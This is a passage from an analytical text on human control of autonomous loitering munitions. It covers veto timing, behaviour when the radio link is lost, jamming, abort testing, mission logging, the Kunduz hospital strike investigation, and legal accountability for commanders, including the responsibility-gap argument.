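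Nobody can respond to an event in the last 15 seconds, so the operator has to allow for what might happen in that time before approving. A car at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in 15 seconds. If the warhead endangers people within 50 metres (another invented figure), the operator should check that no vehicle within about 220 metres is moving towards the radar. The operator should also ignore the other munitions until the dive is over. With a maximum of four engagements, the operator would ignore them for at most 200 seconds of the 90 minutes.

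A compromise would be a veto with a delay. The munition reports that it is about to strike and circles for another 60 seconds before diving, which gives the operator 110 seconds from a distance of 3 kilometres. That is enough time even with the 20-second distraction. However, the munition still strikes if it receives no veto, whatever the reason. A commander might accept this over an uninhabited island, but not in a valley where about a third of the matches would be wrong.

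### What a munition does when the link fails

Manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as needing an operator's approval to strike and allowing the operator to call off the strike if conditions change. Both features depend on a radio link, so before launch the commander has to choose what a munition does when it has no link.

| Lost-link behaviour | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
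| Continue | The enemy cannot stop the mission by jamming | Nobody can stop a mistaken attack |
| Loiter | The link may return within a minute or two | The munition uses fuel and stays within reach of enemy guns |
| Return | The munition leaves the jammed area, and the staff may use it again | It flies towards friendly forces with a live warhead, perhaps without satellite navigation |
| Disarm | The warhead cannot explode in the wrong place | The enemy may recover the munition, and a falling aircraft can still injure people |

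There is a serious case for continuing without a link. If every munition became harmless when it lost its link, the enemy could protect a whole radar battery with one good jammer, and aircraft that relied on the mission would face those radars. But a munition that loses its link can keep searching without starting an attack. If it is also allowed to attack, enemy jamming in effect switches the mission from consent mode to no human control.

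Under the American rule, a weapon must stop or seek further input if it cannot complete an engagement as intended. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) classes this as direct control, in which a person can override the machine, whereas most of the 2012 directive relies on indirect control through design and testing. A munition without a link cannot seek input, so it would have to stop. But a commander who intended it to attack without a link could argue that it was completing the engagement as intended, and so the rule did not require it to stop.

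A link that fails during an approved dive needs a separate rule. In the last five seconds the failure makes no difference, since no order could take effect. Earlier in the dive, turning away is the safer default, but a jammer parked beside the radar would then protect the radar every time. The commander could make an exception where the surroundings cannot change fast enough to matter. A car covers about 560 metres in a 50-second dive, so if the nearest road or house is well beyond that distance, the approval should remain valid until impact.

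The munition also needs to detect reliably that the link has failed. Suppose the command centre sends each munition a short signal every second, and 5% of these signals go missing at random. If the munition treats three missing signals in a row as a lost link, the twelve munitions together will produce about eight false alarms in 90 minutes. Waiting for five missing signals in a row would make even one false alarm unlikely, but a diving munition travels 300 metres in those five seconds. The staff could use the longer wait during the search and the shorter one during a dive.

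For the invented mission, a sequence of behaviours works better than any single one. The munition stops starting attacks as soon as it detects the loss of its link. It circles in its own square for two minutes, then flies to the waiting area outside the boundary. Each munition uses a different height there, because jamming may send all twelve at once. If the link does not return and fuel runs low, the munition disarms and comes down on ground chosen for this purpose. The mission area measures 25 kilometres from corner to corner, and flying that distance takes more than ten minutes, so each munition needs at least that much fuel in reserve.

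The ICRC's demand for a backup matters most at the end of this sequence. If the disarming mechanism fails one time in ten and the backup one time in a hundred, a live warhead remains one time in a thousand, but only if the two share no cause of failure. A backup that disarms the warhead when the battery runs down, for example, still works after the computer has crashed.

### Jamming and terminal guidance in Ukraine

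In Ukraine, jamming has made lost links an everyday problem. Operators on both sides fly small attack drones by video. The signal often breaks up in the last few hundred metres, as the drone drops behind trees and buildings and comes within range of jammers near the target. Manufacturers responded with terminal guidance, software that can steer the drone to a vehicle the operator has already marked, even after the video is lost.

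In its basic form, the software finds the marked object in each new camera frame, predicts where the object will be next and corrects the drone's course. It does not look for targets or check whether people have gathered around the vehicle. The operator has chosen the target, but cannot stop the attack once the link is lost. If that happens 500 metres from the vehicle and the drone flies at 20 metres per second (invented figures), the operator cannot intervene for the last 25 seconds, long enough for someone to walk almost 40 metres towards the vehicle.

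If smoke or a passing lorry hides the marked vehicle, the software has to do more than follow it. A cautious design makes the drone climb away. Another design searches for the object that looks most like the lost vehicle, which may mean choosing between two similar vans on the same street. Sari defines selecting a target as choosing between alternatives, so the software is then selecting a target. "Terminal guidance" covers both designs, so a commander who buys such drones should ask what they do after losing the marked object.

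Armies can keep the ability to abort an attack despite radio jamming. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which jamming does not affect, so the operator can watch and steer almost until impact. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it would not suit twelve munitions crossing one another's paths over 300 square kilometres. For a single attack a few kilometres away, it lets the operator keep control that would be lost with terminal guidance.

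### Missile defence as a hard case

Singapore argues that air defence leaves only seconds for a decision, which is correct for many threats. If an operator took 35 seconds to notice and assess an incoming missile, as in the time budget, a missile flying at 300 metres per second would travel 10.5 kilometres in that time. It would hit the ship before anyone decided whether to veto the defensive fire.

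The usual reply is that people control such a gun in other ways, by deciding when to switch it on, which direction it covers and how fast an object must approach before the gun fires, and that they can shut it down. In the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate said more generally that people can exercise judgement through a system's design, operating parameters, mission planning and activation, without supervising it continuously.

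Norway gave the most precise answer to Singapore. It read the disputed phrase about giving effect to human judgement to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the system at that point. They do not need constant control. Norway also warned that a decision before activation will not always be enough, because the duty of constant care can require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. For example, they may have to switch off a ship's gun when a friendly helicopter approaches. They have time to do this if the helicopter is still two minutes away, even though a missile would not give them that time.

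According to the ICRC, users of close-in guns and of the systems that protect armoured vehicles from incoming projectiles can cancel or suspend an attack when necessary. This ability is a weaker safeguard when the limits set on the weapon are themselves bad, like the overly broad missile criteria of the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado. The British board estimated that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, so a commander should ask how much time a particular threat leaves and not assume that all air defence is too fast for a human veto.

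### Does the reply cover attacks?

Commanders might use the same reasoning to defend an offensive mission without an abort, arguing that they chose when to launch, set strict limits and can end the mission. The comparison with a ship's gun shows where this reasoning fails.

| | Ship's close-in gun | Radar-hunting munitions |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the pace | The incoming missile | The commander's plan |
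| Time in automatic operation | Often minutes | Up to 90 minutes |
| Knowledge of the surroundings | The crew's own radar and lookouts | A survey that goes out of date |
| Shutdown | A switch on board | A radio order that jamming can block |
| Usual cost of holding fire | Damage to the ship and deaths among its crew | A radar survives |

Human control over activation and limits can also work for an attack if the area is empty and the flight is short. Operators can shut the weapon down only while the radio link works. Speed is mostly not a valid excuse for leaving out a human decision, since a munition that has been circling for an hour can usually stay up another minute while an operator decides.

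The exception is a radar that switches on to guide a missile at a friendly aircraft. If the aircraft is 30 kilometres away and the missile averages 1,000 metres per second, the missile arrives in 30 seconds. The munition's dive alone takes 50 seconds, so skipping the human check would not save that aircraft. Skipping it might prevent a second launch, so the commander has reason to prepare a faster check for when friendly aircraft are due, with one person watching only the radars that threaten their route.

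In the United Nations talks, Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If the standard is only care, a commander who planned diligently has met it, whatever the weapon could do afterwards. The ICRC's delegate pointed out that some of the proposed measures require only that a user *can* do certain things, not that the user always does them. For the munitions, that means a working abort on every flight, even if nobody ever needs it. The crew of a ship's gun can meet this standard with a switch, but a command centre has to show that its order will reach the weapon.

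### Proving that an abort works

A munition that turned away from its target in a demonstration on a clear day may not do so in a valley where radio signals are jammed. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC treats testing in realistic and variable operating environments as essential to meaningful human control. Such tests of an abort have to cover the people and the radio link as well as the munition.

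Drills should measure the whole delay, from when something changes at the target to when the munition turns away. Without warning the operator, an instructor sends a car towards a dummy radar during normal mission work, with no live warhead on the munition. Timing each step shows which ones are slow, but the commander should plan with a slow result for the whole sequence. If 60 drills average 42 seconds and 57 of them finish within 55, a sensible planning figure is 55 seconds. In veto mode, that would rule out dives from less than 3.3 kilometres.

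The number of drills matters too. By the rule of three, 60 aborts without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 5%, and that bound applies to the mission only if the drills resemble it. Drills in which the operator knows that a car is coming are poor evidence of how long it takes to notice one.

Tests under jamming should start with a weak jammer and increase its power until the abort stops working. If jamming blocks 60% of messages, a single abort order gets through 40% of the time. If the command centre repeats the order ten times within the two seconds allowed, at least one copy arrives 99.4% of the time, assuming that jamming blocks each copy independently. But a jammer that blocks the channel for three continuous seconds stops all ten. Testers therefore need to record how many messages are lost and how long each outage lasts, and to try jammers in several positions,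 including beside the target.

The same tests should cover failures not caused by jamming. Munitions accept only orders with the right cryptographic key, so that the enemy cannot send false ones, but a munition with yesterday's key will also reject a genuine abort. Testers should also check whether the munition climbs away from houses after an abort, whether the target stays blocked for the other eleven, and whether the screen confirms the turn. If no confirmation arrives, the operator may still have time to order the warhead to disarm. Disarming can work when it is too late to turn the munition, but it does not make the impact harmless. A 20-kilogram munition at 60 metres per second hits with roughly the energy of a small car at 30 kilometres an hour.

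The operator's screen should account for the measured delays by counting down to the last moment when the operator can turn the munition away. A countdown to impact is misleading because it still shows five seconds when that moment has passed.

On the day of the mission, each munition can make a short practice dive over empty ground before it enters the search area, and the operator aborts the dive using that day's keys and radio settings. At a minute each, testing all twelve munitions takes twelve minutes. Any munition that does not turn away in time stays out of the search area.

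## Keeping records and investigating incidents

If a munition hits the wrong vehicle even though the operator ordered an abort, someone has to find out whether the order came too late, it was lost in radio transmission, or the munition received it in time but did not abort. The operator may misremember, and the munition has been destroyed. An outsider can determine what happened only if the staff and the system recorded enough during the mission.

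### What to record

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Orders and limits, with every change and who made it | Whether the commander had allowed this attack |
| Versions of the software, model and signature library | Whether the munition carried what the reviewers approved |
| Sensor data from before and after the match | What the munition could have detected |
| The software's scores, matches and rejected matches | How it classified the object |
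| The operator's screen | What the operator could have known |
| Human actions and speech, with times | Who decided what, and when |
| Link status, and each message sent, received or lost | Whether an order could have arrived |

The live reports sent to the operator are not a sufficient record, because munitions crop their images and leave out data to save radio capacity. The messages that reached the command centre also do not show what the operator saw, because another window may have covered a warning when it arrived.

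To show which software was running, the staff should record a cryptographic hash as well as the version number, because an engineer can change a file without changing the number. The hash is a short code calculated from the whole file, and in practice it changes if anyone alters even one character.

The log should include attacks that the operator refused. If investigators have records only of strikes, they cannot tell whether a wrong match was one in six or one in six hundred.

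### Clocks that agree

Small clock errors can change the result of an investigation. Suppose an abort order reached the munition at 14:20:31 by the command centre's clock. The munition's last message put its last chance to turn away at 14:20:33, so it seems to have failed to carry out an order that arrived in time. If the munition's clock was three seconds fast, that last chance was really at 14:20:30, and the order arrived a second late.

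The command centre can measure the difference by exchanging two messages with the munition:

clock difference = [(T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)] / 2

The command centre sends a message at T1 and receives the reply at T4, both by its own clock. The munition receives the message at T2 and replies at T3, both by the munition's clock. The munition's clock is ahead by the average of T2 − T1 and T3 − T4. If T1 to T4 are 0, 5.0, 5.1 and 4.1 seconds, it is (5.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 3 seconds ahead. The formula assumes that the message and the reply take equally long to arrive. If one takes a second longer, the result is wrong by half a second.

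Satellite receivers also supply accurate time, but an enemy who falsifies their signals can falsify the time too. The staff should therefore repeat the exchange every minute or so and keep the results.

### Protecting the log

A commander or manufacturer may have reason to change a log after an incident. Software can make changes detectable by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it, so that anyone who alters one entry has to recalculate every later one. A person who controls the whole log could still do that, so the command centre should send the latest hash every minute to an office outside the chain of command. A matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the log entries since the hash was sent. If an enemy falsified the munition's position before the log recorded it, the hash will still match.

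Accidental loss is a more common danger. Many airliners' cockpit voice recorders keep only the last two hours, so crews have lost evidence by leaving the power on after an incident. The software should lock a mission's data when the mission ends, and only the outside office should be able to permit deletion. If each of the twelve munitions records one megabyte a second (an invented figure), they produce about 65 gigabytes in 90 minutes, which fits on a memory stick, so storage costs are a poor reason to delete records after a few months.

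### When the weapon destroys the evidence

Most of that data is on board the munition when it explodes. One munition's full record is 5.4 gigabytes, which would take five days to send over the mission's shared link of 100,000 bits per second. Even ten seconds of raw data from around a match would take more than 13 minutes to send.

In consent mode the command centre already has the image and the reasons for the match that the operator examined. The munition can pass the ten seconds of raw data to a neighbouring munition or a relay aircraft over a faster short-range link, which takes eight seconds at 10 million bits per second. The munition should also keep sending its position and link status during the dive, or investigators will know nothing about the last 50 seconds.

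A munition could instead drop a small recorder before it dives. This adds weight, and the enemy may find the recorder first, so its data would need encryption. Where friendly forces hold the ground, investigators can also look for fragments and examine the crater.

### The investigation in order

Once the wounded have help, the investigation has seven steps:

1. Secure the data. Staff copy the logs, leave workstations on until a specialist has saved their memory, and take each witness's statement separately before anyone sees the recordings.
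2. Halt similar missions if the munitions might share a fault.
3. Reconstruct events on a single timeline that gives the source of each entry.
4. Rerun the software on the recorded inputs.
5. Separate technical, human and command causes.
6. Correct the causes and test the corrections.
7. Report the findings, including anything that remains unexplained.

The commander must take the second step without waiting for proof. Suppose munition 4 has struck a civilian weather radar. The other eleven carry the same signature library, and munitions in other units may carry it too. After a Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed in October 2018, airlines kept flying the type until a second crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. In both crashes, the same software pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor readings. Halting a radar hunt leaves friendly aircraft exposed, so the commander may continue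 the hunt with a different weapon.

An incident can have several separate causes. An engineer may have entered the weather radar in the library as hostile, the operator may have approved the match after six seconds without opening the picture, and the commander may have launched using a survey that left out weather stations. For each cause, investigators can ask whether the strike would still have happened if that alone had been different. Good records can also change how they classify a cause. If the screen recording shows that the picture never loaded, what looked like carelessness by the operator was a technical fault. If the operator was following twelve munitions alone, the commander who arranged the staffing shares the responsibility.

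### Why rerunning a learned model may not explain its error

A conventional program should produce the same output from the same input, so if a rerun gives a different result, the recording is incomplete or investigators have the wrong version of the program.

Learned models, such as neural networks, are harder to rerun exactly. Different processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, which can move a score from 0.901 to 0.899. If the munition attacks at 0.900 or above, that change reverses the decision. A model that kept learning in flight is even harder to rerun, because investigators need the model exactly as it was at the moment of the match.

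Even an exact rerun may reproduce the error without explaining it, because the score results from millions of numerical weights, none of which stands for "radar". Investigators can edit the recorded image and see what changes the score. Suppose the model gave a weather radar on a road a score of 0.93. If the score is 0.88 without the dish and 0.41 without the road, the model seems to have relied on the road. But the score may have dropped because the edited image looks unlike anything in the training data. Investigators therefore need access to that data and new pictures of real vehicles on and off roads.

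Investigators can also rerun the model a thousand times on the recorded input, adding slight random noise each time. If the model matches the weather radar to a target in 970 of the runs, it will probably make the same mistake again. If it does so in only 30, the mistake may have depended on an unusual reading. Neither result explains the cause, but the first is a strong reason to ground every munition that uses that model.

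### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

An American attack on a hospital in Afghanistan shows how much investigators can establish from good records, and how a headquarters can have the information needed to stop an attack and fail to use it. The aircraft was not an autonomous weapon, because its crew chose the building and fired the guns. The main source is U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), which CENTCOM (2016), the US military headquarters for the region, published that April.

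The Taliban captured Kunduz, a city of 300,000, on 28 September 2015. Two nights later, American and Afghan special forces fought their way back in and occupied the police chief's compound. They had expected to stay 24 hours but were still there on the night of 2 October, after days with little sleep. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, ran a trauma hospital in the city. The hospital had been on the American no-strike list, a database of protected sites, since October 2014. MSF sent the hospital's coordinates again on 29 September, and at least 35 people at various headquarters received them by email.

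The aircraft, an AC-130U gunship, took off 69 minutes early to support the troops. Its crew had no briefing and no charts of protected sites. An officer emailed them the hospital's location, but the aircraft's data link failed before they received it. Headquarters neither checked that the email had arrived nor tried to pass the information by radio.

That night an Afghan unit planned to clear a building of the Afghan intelligence service, about 500 metres from the Americans. Neither the American ground commander nor the controller who spoke to the gunship could see the building. The crew had moved further away to avoid a threat from the ground, which made their sensors less accurate, and the coordinates they received led them to an open field. About 300 metres from there they noticed a large compound, which was the hospital, and asked whether it was the target. The ground commander consulted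 the Afghans, and the controller then confirmed that it was.

When the gunship came closer, a sensor operator re-entered the coordinates, and this time the camera pointed at the correct building. The operator told the crew, but the navigator never told the controller. Instead, the navigator asked for a description, and the controller passed on the Afghans' description of a compound with an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The crew decided that this description fitted the hospital better.

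They had seen nine people there but no weapons. The controller declared all nine hostile because the Taliban supposedly held the compound. The ground commander, who reported believing the Afghan unit's convoy was under fire near the target, authorised the strike. But the convoy was nine kilometres away, and nobody was shooting at it.

At 2:07 a.m. a crew member radioed the target's coordinates to the operations centre responsible for the aircraft. Nobody there acknowledged them, read them back or plotted them on a map. The crew opened fire at 2:08.

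MSF reached an officer at another headquarters by telephone at 2:19. The operations centre there got the target's coordinates from the crew, so it now had the locations of both the hospital and the target. Its staff asked whether the strike had affected the hospital, which they thought was south of the target. The crew replied that all the effects were in and around the T-shaped building they were attacking. Nobody at headquarters ordered a ceasefire. The officer rang MSF back to confirm the location and reported at 2:33 that the aircraft was hitting the hospital. The controller stopped the attack at 2:38, after the aircraft had fired 211 rounds.

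The investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* reports that MSF later raised the number of dead to 42. The change is a good reason to keep records after the first inquiry closes.

### The records behind the findings

General John Campbell, who commanded the American forces in Afghanistan, said that headquarters knew the hospital's coordinates and had the no-strike list, but did not realise that the target's coordinates matched a location on that list (quoted in The Washington Times, 2015). Several kinds of record made this finding possible. The no-strike database and the emails showed who had the hospital's location. The aircraft's recorder captured the 2:07 call, which headquarters had not written down. An investigator examined the computer to which the officer had emailed the hospital's location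 and found that the message had arrived on 4 October, a day after the strike.

The recorder stamped the call at 21:37:56 universal time, or 2:07:56 in Afghanistan. Headquarters therefore had about a minute at most, and perhaps only a few seconds, to compare the coordinates before the first shot. Before the call, only the crew knew exactly where they were aiming, and they had watched the hospital for 68 minutes. An earlier call could have prevented the attack. Headquarters could still have cut the attack short after the call, and ordering a pause at 2:19, before asking questions, might have prevented up to 19 minutes of firing.

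The aircraft's video and the convoy's tracking data also contradicted the ground commander's account of where the convoy was. MSF said the attack lasted about an hour, but the recorder showed 30 minutes and 8 seconds.

The times are less certain where nobody kept a log. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan states in one place that headquarters realised at 2:25 that the site was a hospital, and in another that the officer brought the news at 2:33, a time based on an interview. At the gunship's average rate of fire, the crew would have fired about 56 rounds in those eight minutes. A recording of the operations centre's screens and telephone calls might have shown which time was correct.

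Recordings need careful interpretation. The first transcript attributed the 2:07 call to the wrong speaker, and the investigators corrected it by listening to the garbled audio again. Soon after the attack, an officer reviewed the aircraft's recording with a legal adviser and concluded that the strike had followed the rules of engagement. The investigators, who also had tracking data, interviews and site visits to draw on, concluded that the strike had broken those rules and the law of armed conflict.

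The invented mission's software could compare every proposed target with the no-strike list before the commander can approve an attack, and log the result. The comparison needs a margin: if the target's location is uncertain by 50 metres, the warhead endangers people within 50 metres and a clinic extends 60 metres from its listed point, the software should block attacks within 160 metres of that point. This check cannot protect a clinic that is missing from the list. MSF had sent the Americans four locations in Kunduz, but three of them were not on their no-strike list until 23 October.

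### Independence and secrecy

Airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash, and the investigators who read them do not work for the airline. Under the international rules for civil aviation, the only purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent further accidents, and courts deal with blame separately. Witnesses therefore have less reason to hide mistakes. The Kunduz investigators had to deal with both prevention and blame. Their orders were to recommend changes in procedure and to inform anyone they suspected of a crime of their legal rights before interviewing them.

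The Kunduz inquiry was also less independent. Campbell ordered it and approved the result, whereas in civil aviation an airline's chief executive would not approve the report on the airline's own crash. According to CENTCOM, the three generals who led the inquiry came from outside Afghanistan to provide an objective view, and they had full access to classified information. They interviewed more than 65 witnesses and gathered over 3,000 pages of documents. But Campbell rejected several of their general findings as unrelated to the direct cause of the strike, and replaced their recommendations. He also appears in the report, pointedly questioning officers by video link about retaking the city, and one of them came away believing that failure was not an option.

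MSF called for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body of independent experts. The commission offered its services but needed the agreement of the American and Afghan governments, and the inquiry did not take place. Clark wrote in *MSF Investigation*, an analysis for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, that early evidence suggested American officials had made false statements in the first days. When the American report came out, MSF (2016) still had many unanswered questions.

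Armed forces have security reasons for keeping investigations internal. A full record can reveal a sensor's range, how crews avoid missiles and which informants supplied a location. An autonomous weapon's record could also show the enemy how to build a better decoy. CENTCOM said it had reviewed the Kunduz report before publication to protect classified information and the identities of those involved. The deletions include the times of most of the crew's conversations, so outsiders cannot fully reconstruct the hour before the attack.

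These reasons justify limiting publication more than letting a commander control the inquiry. Investigators from outside the chain of command that ordered the attack can read secret logs if they have security clearance. A state could also run one inquiry to prevent a repetition and another to decide on blame, with the two sharing recordings but not witness statements.

### Rules and proposals on logging

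The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of IHL. It does not require states to keep logs, so a state could set up an investigation office that has no records to examine. The draft also would not cover a munition that dives into an empty field, although such an incident might warn staff of a problem before anyone is hurt. Later drafts added traceability, and the US directive already calls for auditable data sources. The European Union's AI Act provides for automatic logs, but only in high-risk civilian systems.

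Conn and colleagues want military investigators to examine a system's whole life, from research to use, as aviation investigators do, because the main failure may have occurred years before the accident. They propose that developers keep a database for each weapon system, listing its autonomous functions, the programming techniques behind them, the known risks and the people responsible at each stage. After a wrong match, investigators could find out who had tested the signature library and what risks the testers had recorded. Conn and colleagues expect most of these databases to stay confidential, with a separate public one describing autonomous functions and their risks in general terms.

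The database would hold the weapon's history, so mission logs would still be needed to show what happened on a particular mission. A commander can require both without waiting for a treaty, by refusing to launch any munition whose recorder or clock fails that day's check.

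## The commander's duty to answer to superiors, courts and the public

Records help investigators find out what happened, but they do not oblige anyone to explain it, as accountability does. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines a person as accountable to a forum, such as a superior or a court, if they must explain and justify their conduct to it, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Under this definition, a commander is not accountable to an office where nobody reads the full reports they send, or to journalists who can ask questions but cannot make anyone reply.

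A commander can be accountable for a strike without being guilty of wrongdoing. The commander of the invented mission has to account for a strike that hit a radar as well as for one that hit a bus, and may be able to show that nobody did wrong in either case. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* treats accountability as one of five parts of human control, along with awareness, choice of weapon, control of the context and predictability. Accountability belongs among them because it affects conduct beforehand. An operator who expects to have to explain an approval has a reason to open the picture before giving it.

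### Superiors

Among those the commander answers to, higher headquarters is best placed to prevent harm, because it knows about the mission before launch and can stop it at any time.

| When | What the commander reports | What superiors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Mission limits, expected share of wrong matches, consent or veto mode, lost-link behaviour, any difference from the conditions in the weapons review | Refuse, tighten the limits or provide a better survey |
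| During the mission | Each engagement, any event that cancels the approval, any strike that may have hit civilians | Halt this mission and others that use the same software |
| Afterwards | Results, refused matches, faults and suspected violations, with the records | Order an inquiry, change procedures, discipline people |

The report before launch should contain figures that a superior can dispute, such as "We expect 7% of matches to be wrong, and the operator to miss about a third of those." A superior who reads this can ask where the 7% comes from, but may sign without question if the report says only that "the risk is acceptable."

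Superiors have duties of their own. Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, explains in *Command Responsibility* that commanders must seek out information reasonably available to them and may not rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable. This applies at every level, including the civilian leadership. If a headquarters receives reports of "no civilian casualties" from fifty missions in a row and never asks whether anyone looked for casualties, it has failed in its own duty, whatever the fifty commanders did.

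Sometimes the commander has to refuse an order. People who carry out a manifestly unlawful order cannot use it as a defence, as Rona explains in *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), but few bad orders are as obvious as an order to kill prisoners. In the invented mission, headquarters might tell the commander to search the whole valley in veto mode because friendly aircraft are due within the hour. This is not an order to attack civilians, but the commander knows that about a third of the matches would be wrong and that many dives would be too short for a veto. The commander should refuse this version of the mission, explain why in writing and offer a defensible version, in consent mode and without the road and villages. The same applies if the weapons review does not cover the munition, or if nobody can estimate how often it is wrong.

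A commander needs less justification to suspend a mission than to refuse one, because a suspended mission can be resumed. A wrong strike justifies suspension if its cause could also affect other strikes, as does a failed abort or an expired survey.

Superiors are also poorly placed to judge some failures, since they may have caused them by demanding more targets or faster approvals. Just Security's research on how the American military investigates itself found that a commander's formal or informal signals can significantly affect an inquiry's scope and outcome. Most such inquiries are administrative. If one turns up signs of a crime, the staff should immediately refer the matter to military criminal investigators.

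### What courts can ask

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the main duties of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". A commander who launches munitions at a category of target has decided upon an attack, and remains bound by these duties even when software selects the specific target.

Article 87 of the protocol obliges states to require commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by the forces under their command, and to make sure those forces know their obligations. Under article 86, superiors are not absolved of responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to expect it, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. The United States has not ratified the protocol but, according to Miller, supports many of its provisions.

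The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, turns this responsibility into criminal liability. Under article 28, a military commander is liable if:

1. forces under the commander's effective command and control commit a crime that the court can try
2. the crime results from the commander's failure to control them properly
3. the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it
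4. the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crime, or to refer it to the authorities.

A munition cannot satisfy the first condition, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires an intention to attack them and a munition has no intentions. Without a crime, the commander cannot be liable under article 28, however careless they were. The fourth condition also makes little sense for a munition, which nobody can punish or refer to a prosecutor. Article 28 still applies to the people on the mission. If an operator deliberately approves attacks on ambulances and the commander ignores the complaints, both may be guilty.

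Direct responsibility closes much of the gap left by command responsibility. A commander who sends autonomous munitions into a market to kill shoppers commits the crime personally, as he would if he used artillery shells. Carelessness is harder to prosecute. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers a commander who "should have known" of a crime, but only if a subordinate committed it. Direct liability needs no subordinate, but under the Statute it normally requires intent and knowledge. A careless commander who used a machine rather than a human subordinate can therefore escape both forms of liability.

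The table applies this to four ways of running the invented mission.

| What the commander does | Breach of article 57? | Crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Aims the munitions at a road full of civilian lorries | Yes | Yes |
| Launches in veto mode, knowing that a third of the matches will be wrong | Yes | Possibly, if they knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive |
| Launches without reading the test report | Yes | Probably not |
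| Takes every feasible precaution, but a munition hits the wrong vehicle | No | No |

Rona, who helped to write the statute's detailed definitions of crimes, recalls that the drafters deliberately left out failures to take precautions (the third row) because they thought the standard too vague for criminal punishment. Other law may cover such failures. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that a reckless attack on civilians could be a crime, and many armies can punish neglect of duty. Rona also argues that American law makes some failures of precaution war crimes, because the War Crimes Act refers to a 1907 rule requiring "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings. The rule does not list schools, so the argument applies to them only if they count as buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity.

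Miller instead uses command responsibility as a model for designing human control. Commanders must be able to understand what the weapon can do and tell their forces, limit at least the time and area in which it operates, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected. A commander who never investigates a wrong strike has then broken their own duty, so holding them responsible does not require showing that the machine was guilty. This is a practical answer to the problem of article 28, but it requires little control during the flight. A weapon with a timer, a boundary and a good recorder could meet the minimum without an abort function. The duty to investigate the first wrong strike also does not settle who answers for the people killed in it.

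### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the trouble goes deeper than the wording of a treaty. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap", and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. Together their reasoning runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had some control over it.
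2. An autonomous weapon, especially one that learns, may do things that neither its makers nor its commander could foresee or control.
3. The weapon itself cannot bear responsibility, because it cannot suffer punishment.
4. So for some killings nobody is responsible.
5. Fighting justly requires that somebody can be responsible for each killing, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Matthias wrote about learning machines in general, and his argument ends at the fourth step. The maker of an ordinary machine writes its rules, but a learning machine changes its rules in use, so its maker no longer knows them. Sparrow justifies the last step by arguing that we owe it to the people we kill, including enemies, to have someone accept responsibility for their deaths.

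The best test of the argument is a case in which everyone followed procedure, because carelessness would give us someone to blame. Suppose the commander of the hypothetical mission excludes the road and the villages from the mission area. The survey is ten minutes old, and the munition has passed its tests. The operator checks properly and sees a raised antenna, a matching signal and an empty field. The strike kills two engineers who were testing a new weather radar that was on nobody's list.

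The most direct reply is that the commander is responsible for deploying the weapon, and could foresee strikes of this kind even though nobody could have foreseen this one. On the earlier figures, a sweep of the smaller area causes an average of 0.06 wrong strikes, or about three in fifty missions. A commander who accepts that rate has to explain to the engineers' families why destroying the radars was worth it. This reply defeats the second premise for any weapon whose error rate is known. Being responsible does not make the commander guilty, since the risk may have been reasonable, but Sparrow's last step requires only that someone be responsible. The reply fails if nobody knows the rate, as with a munition that keeps learning in flight. The commander would then be accepting a risk of unknown size, which is a good reason not to launch.

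Others would share responsibility among the engineer who compiled the signature library, the testers, the operator and the commander. This works well when each has been slightly careless and the small faults add up, but in this case nobody was at fault. Sharing can also do harm, because each person may come to expect someone else to catch the mistake. Rona counts this diffusion of responsibility as a risk in itself. Sharing responsibility helps only if each person answers for a named task, such as keeping the list of civilian transmitters, and one person answers for the whole mission.

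A state can be held to account even when no individual is at fault. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation if it violates the rules. But if the commander took every feasible precaution, the strike on the engineers may not have violated any rule, so the families may have no legal claim. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" to close this gap. Under these, a state would pay for certain harms without anyone having to prove a crime. This would serve the families best, but it might do less to make commanders careful unless the cost or the publicity affected the people who plan missions.

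If the company tested the munition honestly and disclosed its error rate, its duties as a developer would not have protected the two engineers. Afterwards, the company should still add the new weather radar to the library, warn every other user and find out whether similar equipment is on its way to market. If it had hidden a known weakness, much of the blame would move to the company from the commander, who relied on false information.

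In the engineers' case, people must explain, correct and pay, but there may be nobody to punish. The same is true when a non-defective artillery shell goes astray. The responsibility-gap argument's premise that some deaths will have no culprit is true, but it does not by itself distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons. The argument is much more persuasive against weapons that have been tested too little for anyone to know the risk of using them.

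### Parliaments, press and victims

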